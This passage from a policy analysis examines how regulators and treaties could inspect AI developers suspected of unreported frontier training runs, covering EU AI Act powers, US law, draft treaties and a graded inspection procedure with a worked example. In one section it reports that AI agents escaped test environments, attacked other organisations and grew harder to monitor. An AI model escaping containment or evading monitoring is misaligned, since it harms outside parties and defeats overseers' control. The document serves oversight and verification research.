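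The disclosure rules deal with a problem that the IAEA never solved in Iran. An accused developer can see the Commission's file after receiving preliminary findings, and has at least 21 days to answer them. In general, only the developer's outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted documents, and they may not pass on what they learn, so they can test a document's authenticity without exposing an informant to the employer. The Commission can still withhold a document in exceptional circumstances.

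### How the Commission has used these powers

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

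Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 says that the developer "shall supply" the information, without distinguishing simple requests from binding ones, and Article 101 allows a fine if the developer doesn't comply. On that wording, the requests are binding despite their title.

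The Commission followed up with questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, describes questions sent on Friday 6 November. The October and November questions may have been in separate letters, since KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company. KultureGeek also reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

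The questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. An honest answer from a developer can therefore still be insufficient under Article 92.

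By early December, about 100 days had passed since the first requests, as long as the training run in the earlier example. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No public account mentions a fine or an evaluation under Article 92.

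If the proceedings open, they may help settle how far the research exemption extends. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the EU's courts accepted that reasoning, a developer would find it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover its unreleased models. But so far the Commission has been questioning known developers about known models, and nobody has publicly tested these powers on a hidden run.

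### Entering a developer's premises

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, provides the only AI-specific power to enter over a developer's objection. The power applies to AI systems, the products built on models. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group of companies developed both the system and its underlying model, as with a chatbot offered by the company that trained its model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

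Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office may open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance". Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help and can call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive" and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach. The judge cannot demand the AI Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.

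The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* is less clear about how much suspicion an inspection requires. The "reasonable grounds" test applies to opening an investigation, but the AI Office may use its powers before it opens one. The amended Act also sets inconsistent standards for national authorities that want the AI Office to look into a company. Under one provision they need "reason to suspect" a breach, and under another they need "well-founded and sufficient reasons".

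A company that refuses an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is about €6.8 million a day, or €685 million over 100 days. The AI Office normally has five years to act on a breach. Draft rules would restart that period after any of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

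None of this gives the AI Office a simple way to investigate an unreported training run. Failing to report a model breaks the rules on models, but the provisions for enforcing those rules include no power to enter premises. If the AI Office inspected the developer's chatbot business, it might find training records, and it is allowed to use what it finds to enforce the AI Act. But if it suspected no violation involving the chatbot and inspected the business to look for the run, the developer would have a good case for challenging the inspection in court. Article 75a also does not let EU officials enter data centres outside the EU, such as one in Memphis.

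### American audits, reports and promises

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers from 2028. These audits are scheduled, so, like the Vienna Document's quota inspections, they don't require or imply suspicion of the developer. A scheduled audit could expose an unreported run if the auditor compares the developer's total computing use with its list of jobs. An auditor who checks only the listed runs would miss it, as nuclear inspectors in Iraq missed undeclared work by checking only what Iraq had declared.

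California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to announce each large training run, so an unreported run may not break any rule. An incident report or a whistleblower could still give officials a reason to ask about such a run.

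Other arrangements depend on the companies' continued consent. In a White House accord signed in September 2026, six technology companies promised internal controls and an external auditor, but the Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to admitting outside evaluators to work inside his company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who are there every day could notice an unexplained computing job sooner than any inspector, but the company can ask them to leave.

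| Power or promise | What triggers it | What it opens | Entry over the developer's objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Information "necessary" to assess compliance | Documents and answers | No |
| AI Act, Article 92 | "Insufficient" information, or a systemic risk to investigate | The model, including code and weights | No; fines |
| AI Act, Article 75a | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" for a formal investigation; no separate test for an inspection | Premises in the EU, records and staff, in cases about AI systems | Yes, with a judge's permission where national law requires it |
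| Illinois SB 315 | The schedule, from 2028 | An audit | No |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publication duties, or an incident | Published policies and incident reports | No |
| White House accord and embedded evaluators | The company's promise | Whatever the company agrees to | No |

### What an American judge would ask

If an American legislature gave a regulator the right to inspect AI developers, the regulator would usually still need a warrant to enter if the developer objected. The Supreme Court established this for workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). An inspector had asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The inspector had no warrant when the owner asked for one, and the Court sided with the owner.

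But the Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. An agency can show either "specific evidence of an existing violation" or that it chose the business under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria. Neither requires the level of evidence that police need to search for proof of a crime.

For declared data centres, an inspection plan would be the easier route. A regulator could decide to inspect every site above 10 MW once every three years, in random order. The judge would only have to check that the plan was reasonable and that this site's turn had come, so the regulator would not need to reveal a tip. But the regulator could not move a suspected site to the front of the queue under the plan.

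A hidden data centre would not be on the list, so the regulator would need specific evidence to get a warrant. If the law requires developers to declare such chips, records linking thousands of undeclared chips to a building should be enough when the owner fails to explain the chips. An anonymous claim that a company is "training something big" probably would not be enough. The warrant might also be narrow. In *Donovan v. Sarasota Concrete* (1982), a federal appeals court held that an employee's complaint about a particular hazard did not justify searching the whole workplace. Similarly, evidence about one data centre would be a poor basis for searching all of a developer's sites.

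The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, which matters because an operator can stop a run within minutes. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms and liquor. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such trades and refused to add hotels, so AI developers would be unlikely to qualify without much heavier regulation. A warrant also cannot create a power to inspect. SB 53 currently gives Californian officials no right to inspect a site where they suspect an unreported run, so a judge would have no inspection to approve.

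### "Sufficiently serious" indications

The inspection powers in Article 75a closely resemble those the Commission already has over suspected cartels. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* made the comparison while governments were still negotiating the amendment. EU courts will therefore probably look to competition cases when they decide how much evidence an AI inspection needs, although they have not yet ruled on this.

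In those cases, the Commission must have "sufficiently serious" indications of an infringement on the day it orders the inspection. It doesn't need proof, since the inspection is meant to find it. Judges consider the indications together, so several weak ones may be enough. The Commission must also tell the company what it suspects, but it doesn't have to disclose the evidence behind its suspicion.

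The courts enforce these limits. In *Nexans* (2012), the Commission ordered a search covering all electric cables, but the EU's General Court found that it had reason to suspect a cartel only in high-voltage cables and annulled the order for all other cables. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission had told its inspectors about a second suspicion that their inspection order did not mention. They found documents about it, and the Court of Justice annulled the later inspections that relied on those documents. If the AI Office used a chatbot inspection to look for a training run, later inspections based on what it found could be annulled too.

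The European Commission must also keep proper records of the interviews it uses to justify an inspection. In 2017 it searched French supermarket groups, partly because of what their suppliers had told it. In 2020 the General Court found one of the Commission's suspicions sufficiently serious but rejected another, which rested mainly on a meeting that looked innocent. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the inspection orders entirely because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews.

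The AI Office would need a power of entry that covers models before it could inspect a developer over an unreported training run. It would then have to name the suspected breach, such as failure to notify a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An engineer's account of the run, recorded at the time and matched by delivery or electricity records, would probably count as sufficiently serious evidence, but a satellite image of a large data centre would not.

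## A procedure for demanding an audit of a suspected training run

No international agreement in force gives inspectors the power to audit a suspected training run. The closest governments came in 2026 was a joint statement on 21 September, endorsed by 22 political leaders. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but the statement isn't binding and creates no agency. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that President Alexander Stubb of Finland, one of the statement's organisers, would personally like a new body similar to the IAEA. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

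Everything else is still a proposal. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued in November that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that even getting developers to list their hardware would require a central body with the power to compel them, and considers this unlikely in the short term.

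### What the proposals leave open

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. They consider only technical feasibility and leave out law, commerce and sovereignty, which cause most disputes about access.

Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice inspections "based on suspicions of non-compliance". They don't say how strong the suspicion must be, who judges it or how soon inspectors must be let in, and they leave the design of the institution to later work. Harack and colleagues treat how certain inspectors must be as a political choice in designing an agreement.

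Baker and colleagues come closer to a graded procedure. They list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence:

- asking for clarification
- investigating the suspicious site or organisation more closely
- using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows
- demanding that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation
- imposing part of a penalty

They don't say how much evidence would justify moving from one response to the next.

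*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the most detailed rules. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to be catastrophic. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft.

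Under the draft, a state must acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. A challenge inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the consensus of an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. The suspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

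The short deadline for access is useful, but the Council decision that comes before it is a serious weakness. The article on challenge inspections does not exclude the suspected state from the vote, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The article also sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

The evidence threshold is also unclear, because the article doesn't define "credible information" and a later article uses almost the same words for a much graver decision. The later article would allow a state to sabotage or bomb the data centre, although normally only as a last resort, if there were "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. A suspected government could reasonably fear that if it accepted the evidence as good enough for a visit, it would also be accepting it as good enough for an attack, so the two decisions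 need clearly different tests.

### Letting the data raise the alarm

With an automatic trigger, no state would have to accuse another. In a proposal from a research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use. Operators could volunteer further measurements. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger a challenge inspection, but they do not say how unusual it would have to be.

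That choice determines whether the system is workable. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a day-long power test raised three false alarms in 2,000 days without a violation. At that rate, 500 monitored sites would produce about 270 false alarms a year. If each one led to an inspection and two countries had most of the sites, both would far exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 20.

An automatic trigger should therefore result in a question to the operator instead of an inspection. Inspectors could handle five extra questions a week, and most operators could answer by identifying a job in their records. Governments would also have to agree on the trigger level before they knew whose site it would flag. Once they published the level, a violator could try to stay just below it, so inspectors should also question some sites at random.

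Automatic triggers are less useful for finding a hidden data centre, because inspectors have no meter there. A government could also withhold its grid data. Inspectors would still need customs records, satellite images and people willing to talk.

### Five steps

This procedure assumes an agreement that requires developers to declare any planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more and any site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. A technical inspectorate gathers the evidence. A standing panel of judges and engineers decides on visits, and members from the suspected or accusing state recuse themselves. Member governments can stop a visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the suspected state can't vote.

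| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time allowed | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One unexplained fact | Inspectorate staff or an automatic trigger | 48 hours to answer | Remote check |
| Order to preserve records | The same fact, linked to a named company or site | Head of the inspectorate | Immediate effect, for 30 days | Deleting records is a breach and can justify going straight to the panel |
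| Remote check | No adequate answer | Head of the inspectorate | 72 hours | The panel considers a visit at once |
| Managed visit | Two independent pieces of evidence about one place, and no adequate explanation | Panel, within 24 hours | Entry within another 24 hours | The operator must switch off its chips, and suppliers stop deliveries |
| Full audit | A visit that contradicts the declaration, or obstruction during the visit | Panel, within 48 hours | 14 days | The chips stay off, and member governments decide on penalties |

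The order to preserve records has to arrive with the question, because asking it alerts the operator. Utilities and chip suppliers should get their orders a few hours earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep sensitive data for only a few days to reduce the risk of leaks, so the order would also have to suspend routine deletion.

During the remote check, inspectors ask for chip serial numbers, meter readings and job records. If the site already logs its work, they can rerun a sample of that work on hardware that both sides trust. MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms describes this method. On a managed visit, inspectors count chips, compare serial numbers and see the job records, but not the model's weights or code. A full audit tests whether the records are true, if necessary by examining the model and its training data under supervision.

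*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it needs a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose highest level includes destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring designed to catch deception. The scheme's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Early full audits would therefore depend heavily on logs and interviews, and a careful violator might go undetected.

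Switching off the chips removes the benefit of stalling, but it is expensive for an innocent operator. If a 40 MW site contains about $1.3 billion of equipment that lasts four years, a week's pause wastes roughly $6 million. The agreement could compensate an operator that lets inspectors in and turns out to be innocent, but not one that causes the pause by refusing. Inspectors also need a way to confirm the pause from outside. A utility can cut power to most sites, but not to one with its own turbines.

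### How much of the run the procedure uses up

If every step takes its full time, inspectors enter seven days after asking the question. The 2015 Iran agreement allowed 24 days, which began only after Iran had answered the IAEA's questions. That is about a quarter of a 100-day training run. If the full run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, it would complete 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days, more than twice the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

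With a 24-day clock, inspectors have to request access by day 76 to arrive before the run ends. A seven-day clock moves that cutoff to day 93. The MIRI draft could in principle be slightly faster, with five days for an answer and one for access, but only if the Council decided immediately.

Sometimes even a seven-day wait is too long. If inspectors suspect a training run at a declared site where the operator could replace it with ordinary work in minutes, the panel should be able to authorise a visit before anyone questions the operator. The Additional Protocol makes a similar exception when delay would defeat a visit's purpose.

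### A 40-megawatt site

Suppose satellite images show an undeclared building with enough cooling for a 40 MW data centre. Customs records show that a trading company has imported about 27,000 H100s and sent none of them to a declared site. An engineer then tells the inspectorate that a large training run started in the building 20 days ago. That many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over 100 days.

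As before, the threshold formula assumes that a mistaken visit does 1 unit of harm, exposing a violation is worth 20, and inspectors have an even chance of finding a violation if there is one. A question does a twentieth as much harm as a visit, an order to preserve records a tenth, and a remote check a quarter. The thresholds are then about 0.5% for a question, 1% for the order, 2.4% for the remote check, and 9% for the visit.

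A full audit could also leak a model, whether or not the developer is guilty. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a leak that does as much harm as 40 mistaken visits, the expected harm rises by 4 units and the threshold becomes (1 + 4) / (1 + 10), or about 45%.

The evidence builds up as follows:

1. Inspectors start at a 1% probability that an undeclared building of this kind is hosting an undeclared run. That is enough for a question.
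2. The missing chips are five times likelier if there is such a run. The probability rises to about 5%, enough for a remote check.
3. The engineer's report is eight times likelier if the run exists. The probability rises to about 29%, enough for a visit.

Asking first is better here, even though the numbers alone would justify going in immediately. An honest owner might clear everything up with a list of serial numbers, and a week isn't long enough for a dishonest one to remove 27,000 chips.

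On day 0 the inspectorate orders the utility and the chip supplier to preserve their records, then sends the owner the same order and asks about the chips. It doesn't mention the run, since that could expose the engineer. On day 2 the owner replies that the site serves cloud customers whose names are confidential. Many honest companies would say the same, so the answer hardly changes the probability. By day 5 the supplier's records have confirmed that the chips went to the building, the utility has reported a steady load of 38 MW, and the owner has refused to provide job records. None of this shows that the chips are training a model, so the estimate stays at about 29%. The panel approves a visit on day 6, and inspectors enter on day 7.

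At that probability, about seven in ten visits would find that the suspected run didn't exist. A visit is justified if exposing an undeclared run does at least five times as much good as a mistaken visit does harm. Someone who thinks an undeclared run is only twice as bad as a mistaken visit should vote against the visit.

The decision also depends on how the engineer knows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the report repeats a rumour about the missing chips, and that someone repeating the rumour would make the same claim whether or not it was true. An engineer who wasn't relying on the rumour would report a real run 40% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time. The probability that the run is real is then only about 6%, too low for a visit. Inspectors should ask the engineer for something the rumour didn't contain, such as the name of the job or the hall it runs in, and check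 it against other records where they can.

Meeting the engineer safely is difficult if the government is helping to hide the run. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. If every employee stays for the same length of time, an informant doesn't stand out. The MIRI draft would also require states to offer asylum to informants and their families.

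Delay could change the panel's decision. If the owner has months to finish the run and rewrite the logs, the chance of finding the run might fall to 10%. The threshold for an audit would then rise to 33%, and the same evidence would no longer be enough. The duty to declare the site is easier to enforce because the chips are still there. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding the chips, the threshold for checking that duty is only about 5%, and by day 5 the inspectors are nearly certain that the owner has broken it.

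Inspectors find that a single job has occupied almost all the chips since the date the engineer gave. If this finding is 20 times more likely with an undeclared run than without one, the probability of such a run rises to about 89%, well above the 45% needed for a full audit. If they had instead found hundreds of small customers using the chips, the owner would face a penalty for failing to declare the site, but there would be no reason to audit the suspected run.

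By then the run has lasted 27 days and used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the amount at which developers must declare a run. A rule that covered only completed runs would give the owner a good defence. The agreement therefore has to cover planned runs, and auditors have to look for the plan in budgets, chip reservations and the training code.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear material leaves traces that can survive for years, but an operator can erase the evidence of a training run. The best remedy is to record evidence before anyone is suspected. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes devices that copy the data passing between chips and calculate a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors receive the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Months later, inspectors can choose a random sample of the data and require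 the operator to produce it in a sealed computing environment. Altered data would not match its fingerprint, and missing data would be obvious.

If this worked, records of computing could be better evidence than particles on a cloth, because they would show what happened and when. But Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and the system would work only at sites where inspectors had installed the devices. It would also still require judgement, because a failed match might come from a software fault. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to escalate an investigation until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice.

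An audit could also let someone copy the model's weights, and whoever has the weights has the model. Nuclear inspections rarely carry a comparable risk, because learning the layout of an enrichment plant doesn't give an inspector the plant. Managed access should work better here than at many nuclear sites, because inspectors seldom need the weights to establish how much computing a run used. Baker and colleagues would ideally have automated tests report only whether the developer has complied. In the example, cutting the chance of a leak from one in ten to one in a hundred would let inspectors act on weaker evidence, lowering the threshold for a full audit from 45% to about 13%.

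The MIRI draft protects confidential information poorly. It requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it gives the United States and China unfiltered access to everything its technical body receives. An American developer could reasonably object that details of its data centre would reach Chinese intelligence.

Private companies own most of these secrets, whereas safeguards agreements are between governments. This difference is smaller than it looks, because private companies run nuclear plants too, and the Additional Protocol's negotiators had to deal with private suppliers. American law already puts government inspectors inside businesses. According to the MIRI draft, the nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without inspectors on site. But a government joining an AI agreement would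 need a domestic law that lets it send inspectors into companies. Otherwise, it could sincerely promise access and then lose in court.

The inspectors may be a bigger problem, because a competitor could easily hire one who had just inspected a rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. An agreement could bar inspectors from working for competitors for a few years, but it would have to pay them enough to accept the ban.

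Routine monitoring helps with several of these problems. Resident inspectors would learn what normal computing jobs look like and could ask about an unusual one without making a formal accusation. If inspectors also visited declared sites at random, a visit based on a tip would look like any other. But routine monitoring covers only sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unmanageable as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. They think tracking every new chip from the factory would mostly limit this search to the start of an agreement.

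The hardest difference to overcome is political. The NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from the inspections that other parties must accept. An AI agreement that exempted the United States and China would leave out the countries most likely to do the largest training runs. Both would have to accept inspections, though either is powerful enough to refuse them. Threatening to stop chip deliveries would also have less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

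The best reply is to make inspections reciprocal. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors because each wanted to see inside the other's factories. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, 95% of bilateral arrangements use inspectors from the two sides. The United States and China could each make ten visits a year to sites in the other's territory without a vote or having to present evidence, and keep the panel for anything beyond that. A government could then act on an engineer's report without revealing it. But it would have to accept ten visits to its own sites in return, and in September 2026 neither government would sign even a non-binding call to explore an institution for verification.
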